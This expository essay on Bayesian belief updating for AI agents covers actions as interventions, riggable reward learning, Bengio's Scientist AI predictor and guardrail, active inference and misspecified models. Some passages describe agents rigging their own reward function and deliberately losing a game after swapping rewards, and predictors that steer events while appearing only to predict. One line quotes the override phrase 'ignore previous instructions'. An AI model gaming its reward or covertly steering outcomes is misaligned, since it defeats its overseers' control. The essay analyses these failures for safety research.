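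Reflection is only reasonable if the agent trusts the process that will change its beliefs. A robot that knows someone will tamper with its memory overnight should not defer to what it will believe in the morning. Conditionalization avoids this problem by specifying the process. A prior and a piece of evidence determine one correct new belief, and an observer can check whether the agent has reached it. Radical probabilism allows for more kinds of learning but does not specify which new belief is correct, so an engineer who adopts it must find another way to decide which changes of belief an agent should trust.

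## Keeping beliefs separate from goals and from the agent's own actions

Strict conditionalization appeals to some designers because it gives an agent's goals no way to influence its beliefs. Bayes' rule computes a posterior from a prior and a likelihood, neither of which contains a reward. In the Tiger problem, an agent that has heard one report of "left" assigns a probability of 0.85 to the tiger being on the left, whether the penalty for meeting the tiger is 100 or 10,000. The larger penalty affects how confident the agent must be of the tiger's location before opening a door, raising the threshold from about 0.91 to 0.999.

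Many AI systems have no such barrier. If developers train a system to give answers that users approve of, the training changes whatever internal quantities produce the answers, including any that represent what is true. An architecture can avoid this by using one component to update probabilities only in response to evidence and another to choose actions. The separation has to hold during training too, because training both components together to earn reward would let the reward shape the beliefs.

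Even an agent with this architecture chooses which evidence to collect. People who want to believe something sometimes read only the newspapers that support it, and an agent might try to steer its beliefs the same way.

### Why an agent cannot plan to persuade itself

The martingale property rules this out, as long as the agent judges the plan by its own probabilities. If $h$ is a hypothesis about something that the action $a$ does not change, and $o$ is the result that the agent sees after acting, the earlier one-line proof becomes

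$$\sum_o P(o \mid a)\,P(h \mid a, o) = P(h \mid a) = P(h).$$

The last step holds if the agent picks $a$ using only what it already knows, because the choice then gives no new information about $h$. The result holds for every action after every history, so every plan leads to the same expected belief. A newspaper that always supports one side can't sway a Bayesian who knows that it always does, because its articles are equally likely whichever side is right.

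Suppose the Tiger agent wants to believe that the tiger is on the left, and decides to keep listening until it has heard "left" two more times than "right", when its belief will be 0.97. If the tiger is on the left, the agent will eventually reach that point. If the tiger is on the right, the chance that it ever does is $(0.15/0.85)^2$, or about 3%. From a starting belief of 0.5, the plan works with probability 0.516. Otherwise the agent listens forever and its belief falls towards zero, so its average belief in the long run is $0.516 \times 0.97 = 0.50$, the same as at the start. In general, an agent with a belief of $p$ has at most a $p/c$ chance of ever reaching a higher belief $c$.

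The agent can still control how much its belief is likely to change. If an agent with 0.85 confidence were paid for being at least 0.80 confident, it would refuse to listen again, because there is about a one-in-four chance that the next report would lower its confidence to 0.50. Separating beliefs from goals therefore doesn't prevent an agent from deliberately avoiding evidence. It also doesn't correct a mistaken world model, so an agent that overestimates how accurately it hears will still become too confident and won't be able to foresee it.

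### The agent's own actions are not evidence

The derivation above replaced $P(h \mid a)$ with $P(h)$. That step fails if an agent interprets its own action as though someone better informed had chosen it. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the mistake with a prize in one of two boxes. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens the correct box. A model learns from records of the expert's choices and their outcomes, but the records don't give the prize's location beforehand.

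As a predictor, the model works well. Before the expert acts, it gives each box a probability of 0.5, and once the expert opens the left box, it correctly infers that the prize is there. Now suppose the model has to choose. It imitates the expert by sampling from its prediction, which amounts to tossing a coin, and picks left. If it then updates on this choice as it would on the expert's, it gets

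$$P(\text{prize left} \mid \text{chose left}) = \frac{1 \times 0.5}{1 \times 0.5 + 0 \times 0.5} = 1.$$

The correct belief is still 0.5, because a coin toss carries no information about the prize. The model predicts a win every time, but the agent wins half the time. An agent that wanted the prize to be on the left could also make itself certain that it was there by choosing left, which the martingale property is supposed to rule out.

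The remedy is to treat the action as an *intervention*, a variable that the agent has set itself and that is therefore no evidence about the causes that would otherwise have produced it. Researchers write this as $\mathrm{do}(a)$. If $\theta$ is the hidden fact that guides the expert, the two updates are

$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a), \qquad P(\theta \mid \mathrm{do}(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a).$$

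The correct version on the right leaves out $P(a \mid \theta)$, the probability that the expert would have taken this action. The agent learns from the effects of its action but not from having taken it. To apply this rule, the agent must know the causal structure. For example, if someone placed the prize in whichever box the agent chose, the choice would determine where the prize was.

A Bayes filter for a POMDP uses the agent's action only to select the transition and observation probabilities, so it never treats the action itself as evidence about the hidden state. That mistake can arise when one model learns to predict whole sequences of actions and observations and then produces some of the actions itself.

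Ortega and colleagues also tested a repeated version with five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert chooses the best machine with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. A model that imitates the expert starts with a probability of 0.20 that each machine is the best. Suppose it tries machine 3 and wins nothing. If the model treats its choice as an intervention, the failure lowers the probability for machine 3 to 0.08. If it also counts the choice as evidence, the probability rises to 0.33. The choice multiplies the odds of machine 3 against any other machine by six, and the failure only divides them by three, so each failure on machine 3 makes the model more confident that machine 3 is the best.

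A model that made this error settled on a wrong machine in two of the three reported runs, while the version with interventions came to favor the best machine in all three. In one run, the model with the error chose the same wrong machine in 19 of 20 rounds and won five times. Three runs are only an illustration, but the arithmetic explains the pattern. The correct version amounts to Thompson sampling, a known method in which an agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its beliefs and acts as if it were true.

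Language models face a form of the same problem, since the text they have already produced becomes part of the input for the next word. A person who writes "the menu has cheeseburgers" has probably seen the menu. Sampling the same sentence from a model gives no new information about the menu, but if the model processes the sentence as though a person had written it, it will treat the claim as established. Ortega and colleagues expect this error to have a small effect when other observations reveal the hidden facts, and a large one when those observations are ambiguous.

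Training can teach a model to keep its beliefs separate from its own actions. Researchers have proposed a method in which the model acts first, and an expert who knows the hidden fact then reveals what the right action would have been. The training penalizes the model for giving the expert's action a low probability, while the model's own action remains in the history. This requires an expert who is available during training. If there are only recorded demonstrations, the record becomes unusable once the model's action differs from the expert's, because nobody knows what would have happened next in the same hidden situation. The same researchers described learning from such records as an open problem in 2021.

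### When actions determine what there is to learn

An agent that treats its actions as interventions can still steer its learning if the value of what it is learning about depends on its actions. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study agents that learn what their goal should be while they pursue it. In their main example, a child will adopt the career recommended by whichever parent it asks first. Banking brings a reward of 10 and medicine brings 1, so the child would prefer to "learn" that it should become a banker.

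The outcome depends on what the child believes about its parents' answers.

| Child's belief about the answers | Chance of "banker" if it asks its mother | Chance of "banker" if it asks its father | Kind of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both say "banker" or both say "doctor", equally likely | 0.5 | 0.5 | Uninfluenceable |
| Each answers independently, with equal chances | 0.5 | 0.5 | Unriggable, but influenceable |
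| Mother says "banker", father says "doctor" | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

A process is *riggable* if the agent's choice of actions can change the reward function it expects to end up with. In the example, the child chooses its goal by choosing whom to ask, and it would even accept a loss to do so. Suppose that reaching the mother lowers the reward by 2 whichever career the child adopts. If the child asks her, a banker gets 8 instead of 10 and a doctor gets −1 instead of 1, so asking her is worse by both standards. The child still asks her, because it will then judge the result as a banker and receive 8, whereas if it asked the father it would become a doctor and receive 1.

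*Unriggable* learning has the martingale property, so the agent can't change the average, but it can still manipulate the learning process. In another example by Armstrong and colleagues, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is normally rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can choose to swap the rewards so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. Whether or not it swaps them, it has a 50% chance of being rewarded for a white victory, as the martingale property requires. But losing is much easier than winning, so the agent swaps the rewards and then loses on purpose.

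A process is *uninfluenceable* if the correct reward function depends only on the environment, and the agent's observations serve only as evidence about which environment it is in:

$$P(R \mid \text{history}) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\,P(\mu \mid \text{history}),$$

where $R$ is a reward function and $\mu$ an environment. If the parents always agree, asking either one reveals a fact that was there all along. If they answer independently, there may be a world in which the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". Asking her makes banking certainly right in that world and asking him makes it certainly wrong, so the world itself contains no answer to discover. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. The converse holds, in expectation, only if the set of possible environments is large enough.

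Bayesian updating therefore keeps an agent's goals from influencing its beliefs only when those beliefs are about facts that the agent's inquiry doesn't create. A designer can often arrange this by having the agent treat an instruction as evidence about such a fact. If the child took its parents' answers as evidence about which career would suit it, and already knew what each parent would say, it would learn nothing by asking and have no reason to ask one rather than the other.

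### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose Scientist AI, a system based on this separation. They argue that current training can give AI systems unintended goals, both by teaching them to imitate people and by rewarding them for results. Scientist AI would instead have a world model that generates theories to explain data and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions. It would explain events and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals of its own. People could use it for research or as a guardrail that estimates the risk of actions proposed by other AI systems.

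Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) develop the argument mathematically in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Their Predictor, $Q$, takes questions about true-or-false statements, such as whether it will rain in Montreal on a certain day. It is trained to match the posterior $P_n(\cdot) = P_0(\cdot \mid D_n)$, where $P_0$ is a broad prior over causal models of the world and $D_n$ is a fixed dataset of $n$ observations. The training objective measures how far $Q$ is from this posterior and is zero only when they match. A second trained component, the Explainer, proposes unobserved statements that might bear on a question, such as the steps of a possible proof. The Predictor estimates their probabilities and averages over them.

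Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor honest if its answers depend only on the prior, the class of models and the data, and not on the effects of giving those answers. An honest Predictor can still be wrong if its data are insufficient or its prior is poor. The design is supposed to produce this honesty by distinguishing claims from facts in the dataset and by never rewarding a prediction for its effects during training.

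### "Someone claimed X" and "X"

An ordinary language model learns to continue text whether or not the text is true. Scientist AI would first convert its sources into two kinds of records, a process Bengio and colleagues call epistemic contextualization. It would record direct measurements, outputs of computer programs and proven statements as facts, and almost everything else as claims made by a particular source at a particular time. A Flat Earth Society page stating that the Earth accelerates upwards would enter the dataset as evidence that the society made this claim in 2025, not that the claim is true.

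Suppose a statement X has a prior probability of 0.20, and an industry group would publish it with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.6 if it were false. Recording that the group published X multiplies the odds of X by 1.5 and raises its probability to only 0.27, whereas recording X as a fact would raise it to 1. The model must also represent how the claims arose. If ten websites copied the group's statement and the model treated them as ten independent sources of the same quality, the probability would rise to 0.94, even though the copies add no evidence.

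Most human text consists of claims, so a Predictor trained on such records might learn only what people tend to say. To prevent this, the design requires the Explainer to include "X is true" among the possible explanations whenever a record states that someone claimed X. Training then gives the Predictor practice in estimating whether claims are true, even in subjects with few direct measurements. Users could later ask either whether X is true or whether a certain person would say so, and get different answers.

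Bengio and colleagues explicitly assume that the Predictor will interpret "X is true" as people do. They expect this because one fact can explain many claims, made by different people in different languages, more compactly than a separate explanation for each claim. They propose testing this with pairs of questions that differ only in whether they ask about a fact or a claim. The assumption is most doubtful where people share a misconception, because "X is true" and "people generally believe X" then explain the same texts about equally well.

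The conversion would also turn goals into data. A threat to resist being shut down would become a record that a person or a character made it, and the Predictor would have to explain the threat rather than continue it. Similarly, a malicious web page containing the words "ignore previous instructions" would become a record that somebody wrote them.

### Training that ignores the consequences of predictions

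A published prediction can change what happens. For example, a forecast that a bank will fail could lead customers to withdraw their money and so cause the failure. If developers choose between two predictors by their accuracy after release, they might favor the one whose forecasts cause the events they describe. Repeated selection of this kind could produce a system that steers events while appearing only to predict them.

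The design therefore forbids any training signal that favors a predictor because of the actual, predicted or desired consequences of releasing its answers. The ban covers the objective, the updates to the network and the choice of which saved version to use. Anything that happens after release can enter a later dataset as an ordinary record, but can't influence the current training run. LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, calls this rule "the heart of the safety case" in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), its announcement of the paper.

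The Predictor must still be able to *estimate* the effects of its answers. Following Ortega and colleagues, the design treats a released prediction as an intervention. For example, a user can ask for the probability that a bank fails given $\mathrm{do}(\text{publish } q)$, where $q$ is the published probability of failure. Publishing $q$ can change the Predictor's beliefs about the future but not about the past. The forecast is consistent if the Predictor's answer to this query is also $q$.

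There may be several consistent forecasts. Customers might leave their money alone if they read that the risk is 1% and withdraw it if they read that the risk is 90%, so either forecast would be accurate once published. Choosing between them is a decision about what should happen, so Bengio and colleagues assign it to separate code with explicit rules that people can audit. The same code contains a guardrail that withholds an answer if the Predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the probability of a specified harm by more than a set amount.

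They also give a mathematical version of the rule. Suppose a marker moves one step left or right along a line, and the probability of a step to the right equals the Predictor's published forecast, for any forecast from 1/4 to 3/4. Every forecast in that range is accurate, so requiring accuracy doesn't stop the Predictor from steering the marker. The added condition is that swapping futures with equal prior probability must change the Predictor's answers only by the same swap. Left and right are mirror images here, so a Predictor that forecasts 0.75 at position +3 must forecast 0.25 at −3. It can't steer the marker to +5 from both positions, since that would require a forecast of 0.75 at both. It could still steer the marker to 0, which is its own mirror image, so the condition limits steering but doesn't rule it out.

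### The bound on dangerous predictors

Removing the reward for consequences doesn't guarantee a harmless result, because a network might acquire a dangerous pattern of errors by accident. Bengio and colleagues therefore bound the probability of this. They call a Predictor dangerous if deploying it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harm, compared with giving no answers at all, by more than a chosen threshold. The posterior $P_n$ supplies the probabilities for this comparison. At every step $t$ of training, the bound is

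$$P(\text{the Predictor at step } t \text{ is dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}.$$

To define the factors, they sort all possible Predictors into bands with similar values of the training objective, so that every Predictor in a band is about equally far from the posterior. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the network's parameters are random. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training multiplies that fraction in any band. If at most one in a billion Predictors in each band were dangerous before training, and training raised that fraction at most a thousandfold, the probability of getting a dangerous one would be at most one in a million.

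The proof multiplies the fraction in each band by the probability that training is in that band, then adds the results. The theorem is therefore informative only to the extent that we have good reason to think both factors are small. If training raised the dangerous fraction from one in a billion to nearly one, $C_{\text{bad}}$ would be close to a billion and the bound would exclude nothing.

The argument for a small $R_{\text{shell}}$ is that serious harm usually takes many coordinated errors. In one of the paper's examples, the Predictor is the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and severe harm to 100 users requires it to approve 100 dangerous replies to each of them. If 1% of Predictors made any given error and the errors were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 would be $10^{-20000}$. That fraction is so small almost entirely because of the independence assumption. If a single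 internal feature caused a network to underestimate harm to vulnerable people, all the errors could occur together, and the fraction might be close to 1%. Bengio and colleagues don't assume independence in the theorem, and they note that the argument weakens if harmful errors line up with changes that have little effect on the training objective.

The argument for a small $C_{\text{bad}}$ is that no training signal points towards dangerous Predictors, so training could concentrate on them only through an accidental link with something that does affect it, such as gradient size. Nobody can calculate either factor for a real system. Researchers could look for dangerous Predictors with similar training scores. Finding many would refute the claim that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small, but finding none would not prove it, especially since random networks almost never predict well and so provide few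 samples from the bands where training ends.

### What the safety argument leaves open

No finished algorithm yet exists for turning sources into claims and facts. Bengio and colleagues specify what the process must achieve, but not how to achieve it for ordinary text, which mixes measurement, opinion, quotation and fiction. If the process records a false claim as a fact, the claim gets a probability of 1, and later evidence can't lower it.

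They also don't show that the posterior reflects the relevant hazards. The theorem measures danger by $P_n$, so if the data contain too little information about a certain kind of harm, a Predictor can match the posterior perfectly, pass the test and still approve a harmful action. Even if the posterior gives the correct risk for each answer, many individually acceptable answers might add up to an unacceptable risk. The argument separately assumes that the guardrail is adequate over a whole deployment.

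The accuracy claims apply in the limit of unlimited data and computation. No computer can come close to calculating exact posteriors over causal models of the whole world, and the paper leaves to future work how large the error is when computation is finite. It also requires realizability, meaning that a correct model is among the hypotheses.

LawZero notes that the argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or larger agents built around the Predictor. Its claim of "no trade-off between accuracy and safety" goes further than the theorem, which concerns how rare dangerous Predictors are and doesn't show that the system would predict well. A guardrail that withholds answers also makes a system less useful, even if its predictions are accurate.

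### Whether causal knowledge requires action

Critics of Scientist AI object that a system that only observes can't learn what causes what. Suppose half of a population takes a vitamin, half is in good health, and 85% of people are either healthy and take the vitamin or unhealthy and don't. The vitamin might improve health, or healthy people might be more inclined to take it. Both hypotheses can fit the data perfectly, so observing more people would not change the odds between them. An experiment that assigned the vitamin by coin toss would distinguish them, because the 85% figure would stay the same if the vitamin caused the difference and fall to 50% if it did not. The critics add that an AI system barred from running its own experiments would fall behind systems that can.

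The mathematical point is correct, but it concerns where the data come from, not who collects them. A dataset that includes reports of randomized trials contains the results of interventions, even though the Predictor performed none of them. One participant in the Alignment Forum discussion of *Causal confusion as an argument against the scaling hypothesis* notes that people, too, learn most of their science from books and papers. Background assumptions also help. Scientist AI excludes models in which an effect precedes its cause, which settles many cases where the order of events is known.

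If nobody has done the experiment and no such assumption applies, a Bayesian predictor should remain uncertain and could identify the most informative experiment. The 2025 proposal relies on this, and Bengio and colleagues argue that probabilistic predictions can guide experimental design without an agent trained by reinforcement learning. People or separate code would still have to decide which experiments to run, which may slow the work.

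Some alignment researchers accept that a scientific AI will act, but argue that doing science would make it update approximately as a Bayesian. They consider a *value learner*, an agent that tries to satisfy human preferences while still learning what they are. To do research, it must keep several conflicting hypotheses in mind, shift its confidence between them as evidence arrives, choose experiments whose benefits justify their risks, and recognise when a model no longer applies. It would use the same skills to recognise when its model of human preferences was unreliable, and would then avoid drastic actions and study people further. On this view, an agent that could not notice such problems would also be too incompetent at science to be very dangerous.

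The argument is better evidence that such an agent could do this than that it would. People who reason carefully in a laboratory can be careless about their own lives, and an AI system might likewise apply its scientific skills to chemistry but not to its goals. The argument also assumes that the agent treats human preferences as a fact to discover. If the agent could change what people want, or choose whose answers counted, it would have the same incentives as the child choosing which parent to ask, and better scientific skills would help it act on them.

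### Preferences written as probabilities

Active inference takes the opposite approach to Scientist AI and expresses goals in the language of belief. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues developed it as a theory of the brain, and other researchers have used it to build artificial agents. Instead of a reward function, the agent has a probability distribution $\tilde P(o)$ over observations, which gives high probability to the observations it prefers. In a common version, it chooses the action with the lowest *expected free energy*,

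$$G(a) = \mathrm{KL}\big(P(o \mid a)\,\|\,\tilde P(o)\big) + \sum_s P(s \mid a)\, H\big(P(o \mid s)\big).$$

The first term measures how far the agent's predicted observations are from its preferred ones. The second term uses entropy, $H$, a measure of uncertainty, and leads the agent to avoid states whose observations would give it little information.

Suppose an agent in the Tiger problem believes with probability 0.85 that the tiger is on the left, and its preferences assign probability 0.99 to finding the reward and 0.01 to finding the tiger. Opening a door reveals what is behind it, so the second term is zero for both doors. The first term is 0.28 for opening the right door and 3.49 for opening the left, so the agent opens the right door, which has the lower total.

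Two distributions now describe the same future event. The agent predicts the reward with probability 0.85 and "prefers" it with probability 0.99. If it used the preferred distribution as an ordinary prior to infer where the tiger was, it would become 99% sure that the right door was safe only because it wanted the reward. Ortega and colleagues warn of a similar error in systems that choose actions by assuming that they will succeed, because this assumption gives them false information about hidden facts.

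Active inference agents of this kind avoid the error by using the two distributions at different stages. The agent infers the present state from its observations, its transition rule and its prior over states, and it uses the preferred distribution only to compare actions. The separation therefore depends on how designers write the algorithm, as it does for an agent with a reward function. This separation is weaker in some accounts of bodily movement, where the agent's preference is briefly a false belief. The agent predicts that its arm will rise, maintains that prediction by giving less weight to sensations showing that the arm has not risen, and moves until the prediction comes true.

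Critics ask what the vocabulary of probability adds if preferences have to stay out of the inference anyway. A preferred distribution can also behave oddly as a goal. In the Tiger example, a guaranteed reward would score slightly worse than a 99% chance of one, because the 99% chance matches the preferred distribution exactly. Supporters often present expected free energy as the extension to future events of the quantity that variational inference (an approximate form of Bayesian updating) minimises. In 2021, Beren Millidge, Alexander Tschantz and Christopher Buckley showed that what they consider the natural extension discourages exploration. Agents that minimise expected free energy therefore seek information because of the formula their designers chose, not because action is treated as inference.

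## When every hypothesis in the model is false

The arguments for conditionalization take an agent's hypotheses as given. Whether updating also leads to accurate beliefs depends largely on whether one of those hypotheses is true, a condition called realizability.

### What updating guarantees when one hypothesis is true

Suppose an agent gives prior probability $w$ to a hypothesis $h^*$ that is in fact true. Its probability for a whole sequence of observations is an average over its hypotheses, so it can't fall below $w$ times the true probability:

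$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \sum_h P(h)\,P(x_1,\dots,x_n \mid h) \;\ge\; w\,P(x_1,\dots,x_n \mid h^*).$$

If the agent gives the true hypothesis a prior probability of $w$, its total surprise is at most $\ln(1/w)$ higher than that of an observer who knew the truth from the start. If $w$ is one in a million, the difference is at most 13.8 nats over the agent's whole life. A persistent error in its predictions would eventually add more surprise than that, so its probabilities for the next observation must approach the true ones.

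The agent can predict well without identifying the true hypothesis, since two hypotheses may imply the same observations. In 1949, Joseph Doob proved that under certain conditions the posterior also converges on the true hypothesis. *Robust Control under Stationary Ambiguity* (2026) states a version of his theorem in which the observations are independent draws from a distribution that depends on a hidden parameter, and different values of the parameter give different distributions. If the parameter is drawn from the agent's prior, the posterior converges on its true value with probability 1.

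Under Doob's theorem, the agent's prior determines which failures are negligible. *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (2018) discusses the objection that the theorem would apply even to an agent that put its whole prior on one value, although that agent would be wrong if any other value were true. *Posterior Consistency in Parametric Models via a Tighter Notion of Identifiability* (2025) points out that the theorem also doesn't identify the values at which the posterior might fail. With finitely many parameters and a prior spread over all their values, these exceptions are usually too few to matter, but with infinitely many parameters there can be many.

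For example, an agent observes whole numbers that take the value 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8 and so on. For each $k$, it has a hypothesis that gives the numbers up to $k$ almost exactly these probabilities and says that larger numbers never occur. It also has one bad hypothesis, under which the probabilities start at 1/4 and fall by a quarter at each step. The prior therefore includes hypotheses as close to the truth as we like, but the first number above $k$ refutes hypothesis $k$. After 1,000 draws, the largest number is typically about 10. The data are then roughly $e^{290}$ times more likely under the hypotheses not yet refuted than under the bad one. But if the prior for hypothesis $k$ is proportional to $e^{-4^k}$, those hypotheses had a prior probability of only about $e^{-1{,}000{,}000}$. The agent therefore becomes certain of the bad hypothesis,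 and more data does not correct it.

Less contrived priors can also fail. Freedman and Diaconis (1983), in *On Inconsistent Bayes Estimates in the Discrete Case*, took a well-behaved prior over distributions on the integers and showed that mixing in a single extra distribution with positive probability can stop the posterior from converging on the truth. Diaconis and Freedman (1986), in *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates*, found further examples in estimating the centre of a distribution, some with the widely used Dirichlet prior.

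Lorraine Schwartz gave a condition in 1965 that rules out the failure in the example. The prior must give positive probability to the hypotheses within any KL divergence of the truth, however small. In the example, every hypothesis $k$ is infinitely far from the truth by this measure, because it gives probability zero to numbers that do occur. *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* (2016) suggests that Doob's theorem may be all a Bayesian needs, but that a statistician who wants convergence for every possible truth must restrict the choice of prior.

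In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a related theorem about agreement between two agents who have different priors but see the same observations. As QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* explains, if every event that has probability zero for the second agent also has probability zero for the first, then the first is certain that their probabilities for the entire future will converge. Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, describe the two-way version of this condition as agreement on which events are possible.

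The condition is stricter than it sounds. Suppose one agent is certain that a coin is fair, and another considers every probability of heads from 0 to 1 equally likely. The second agent gives probability zero to a long-run frequency of heads of exactly one half, which the first considers certain. If the coin is fair, their predictions for the next toss will converge, but they will never agree about the whole future.

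### Why a true hypothesis is hard to include

A hypothesis is true if it gives the right probabilities for what the agent observes. It doesn't need to be a complete model of the world, which would have to include the computer running the model. "Heads has probability 0.5" is true of a fair coin, although it leaves out the physics of the toss. But what a household robot observes depends on the weather, the residents' plans and other people's software, and a model small enough for the robot to run is unlikely to get all the probabilities right.

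Other agents are also hard to model because their behavior may depend on what they expect the agent to do. Game theorists say that an agent's prior contains a *grain of truth* if it gives positive probability to the strategies that the other players actually use. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each player considers only strategies that cooperate until some fixed round, or until the opponent defects, and then defect forever. The best response to any belief about these strategies is another strategy of the same kind, so each player's prior contains a grain of truth. If we add tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response may no longer be in the set. The grain of truth problem is to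 find a large set of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about its members.

The difficulty is self-reference. If two agents predict each other by simulation, neither simulation ever finishes. An agent could also request a prediction of its own action and then do the opposite. Leike and colleagues use a *reflective oracle*, a hypothetical device that answers whether a program will output 1 with probability greater than $p$, even if the program itself queries the oracle. When the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may answer at random. Suppose a program queries the oracle on whether it will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle answers yes or no with equal probability, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, so neither answer is false.

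With such an oracle, they construct a set of strategies that contains every computable strategy and the best responses of Bayesian agents whose priors cover the set. A Bayesian agent's hypotheses can then include a true one about opponents as powerful as itself. A computer can approximate the oracle with a sequence of guesses that converges on the right answers, but no general method can tell when a guess has become accurate. They describe the result as purely theoretical.

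A true hypothesis still doesn't guarantee good actions. Bayesian agents who know the game, and know that the others are Bayesian, come to play an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than a small amount by switching strategy. They can fail to reach one if they don't know the game. Leike and colleagues give an example with matching pennies, in which player 1 wins a round if the pennies match and player 2 wins if they differ. Player 1 repeats "heads, heads, tails" and player 2 always plays heads, so player 1 wins two thirds of the rounds. Either player could win every round by changing its play, but neither will try if each has a prior that gives high probability to a world in which any departure from its routine ends all rewards forever. Each predicts its own rewards correctly, but because it never departs from its routine, it never gets the evidence that would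 correct this belief.

Agents that use Thompson sampling avoid this trap, because they sometimes act on hypotheses they consider unlikely and so explore more. If every agent uses Thompson sampling, the probability that each is playing an approximate best response approaches 1. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends the approach and constructs an agent with consistent beliefs about its own future policy.

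### A fair coin and two false hypotheses

When every hypothesis is false, Bayes' rule still compares them with each other. For independent observations from a true distribution $p^*$, the log-odds between two hypotheses change on average by

$$\mathrm{KL}(p^* \,\|\, h_2) - \mathrm{KL}(p^* \,\|\, h_1)$$

per observation in favor of $h_1$. The belief therefore moves towards the hypothesis with the smallest KL divergence from the truth, even if that hypothesis is poor.

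Suppose a coin is fair, but an agent considers only two possible probabilities of heads, 0.4 and 0.7, and starts with equal belief in each. Each head multiplies the odds of 0.4 by 4/7, and each tail doubles them. The divergence from the truth is 0.020 nats for 0.4 and 0.087 for 0.7, so the log-odds of 0.4 grow by the difference, about 0.067 nats per toss on average. After 50 heads and 50 tails, the odds are about 790 to 1, and the agent is 99.9% sure of a false hypothesis. After 100 tosses, there is still a 14% probability that the evidence favors 0.7 by chance, but after 1,000 tosses this falls below one in a thousand.

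The evidence has also made the agent's predictions worse. At the start, averaging its two hypotheses gave the agent a probability of 0.55 for heads. Now it gives heads 0.40, which is twice as far from the correct 0.50. It would pay up to 0.60 for a bet that pays 1 on tails, although the bet is worth only 0.50. A second agent with the same hypotheses and a different prior would eventually agree with it, so agreement between Bayesians is no sign that they are right.

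Now suppose that the agent considers only 0.4 and 0.6. These are equally far from the truth, so the log-odds follow a random walk with no average drift, moving by $\ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405$ with every toss. A lead of 12 heads over tails makes the agent more than 99% sure of 0.6. The probability that it is at least that sure of one hypothesis or the other is 27% after 100 tosses and 91% after 10,000. The random walk keeps returning to zero, so the agent will keep switching between near-certainty in one hypothesis and near-certainty in the other. Yet when it is 99% sure of 0.6, it puts the chance that it will ever be 99% sure of 0.4 at no more than about 1%, even though this is bound to happen.

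Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved a general version of both results. Under certain conditions, the posterior concentrates on a limited set of hypotheses, but the set can contain more than one, and the posterior need not converge within it. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, give conditions under which the posterior concentrates near the hypotheses with the smallest KL divergence, even when there are infinitely many parameters. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, observe that if an agent's beliefs also determine its actions, those actions may never converge either.

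The working paper *Misspecified Bayesianism* finds that if an agent's model of its evidence may be wrong, Bayes' rule places essentially no restriction on its posteriors over a finite set of states, provided that it gave every state some prior probability. Suppose an agent's belief that a tiger is behind the left door goes from 0.50 to 0.90 whatever it hears. With a correct model, this would violate the martingale property. But the agent might have given probability 4/9 to a report that would have ruled out the left door but never comes. Its expected posterior was then $5/9 \times 0.90 + 4/9 \times 0 = 0.50$, as the property requires. An observer who sees only the agent's beliefs therefore can't tell whether it is ignoring Bayes' rule or applying it to a false model.

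### A good hypothesis that the posterior misses

In the coin examples, the agent had no good hypothesis to find. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, show that the posterior can also miss a hypothesis that predicts well. (A shorter, revised version appeared in a journal in 2017.)

In their main experiment, each observation consists of 50 inputs and one output. The output is 0.1 times the sum of the first four inputs, plus noise. The learner compares 51 linear models, which use none of the inputs, the first one, the first two, and so on up to all 50. Its prior favors the smaller models. Each model falsely assumes that the noise has the same variance in every observation. A coin toss makes about half of the observations "easy", meaning that all their inputs and their output are exactly zero. The others have a noise variance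 of 1/20, so the average is 1/40.

One of the learner's hypotheses has the correct four coefficients and a noise variance of 1/40, which equals its average squared error. This hypothesis has the smallest KL divergence from the truth and predicts the output as well as possible. But the Bayesian posterior gave more weight to models with too many inputs. Over the first 100 observations, the learner's squared error averaged about three times that of the best hypothesis, and the learner overestimated its accuracy. It recovered only with much more data, and needed more still when there were 100 possible inputs. When Grünwald and van Ommen gave every observation the same noise variance, Bayesian updating performed very well, and the extra inputs did no harm.

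The easy observations, in which the inputs and output are all zero, lead to overfitting. Any model that predicts zero when all the inputs are zero fits them perfectly, so they favor hypotheses with very little noise. These hypotheses need extra coefficients to account for the scatter in the other observations. The overfitted models make the same prediction at zero and different predictions elsewhere, so their average has little uncertainty at zero and more elsewhere. This imitates the varying noise that no single model in the set can express. As a result, the average can have a better logarithmic score, the measure of fit used in Bayesian updating, than the best single hypothesis, even though it predicts the output badly.

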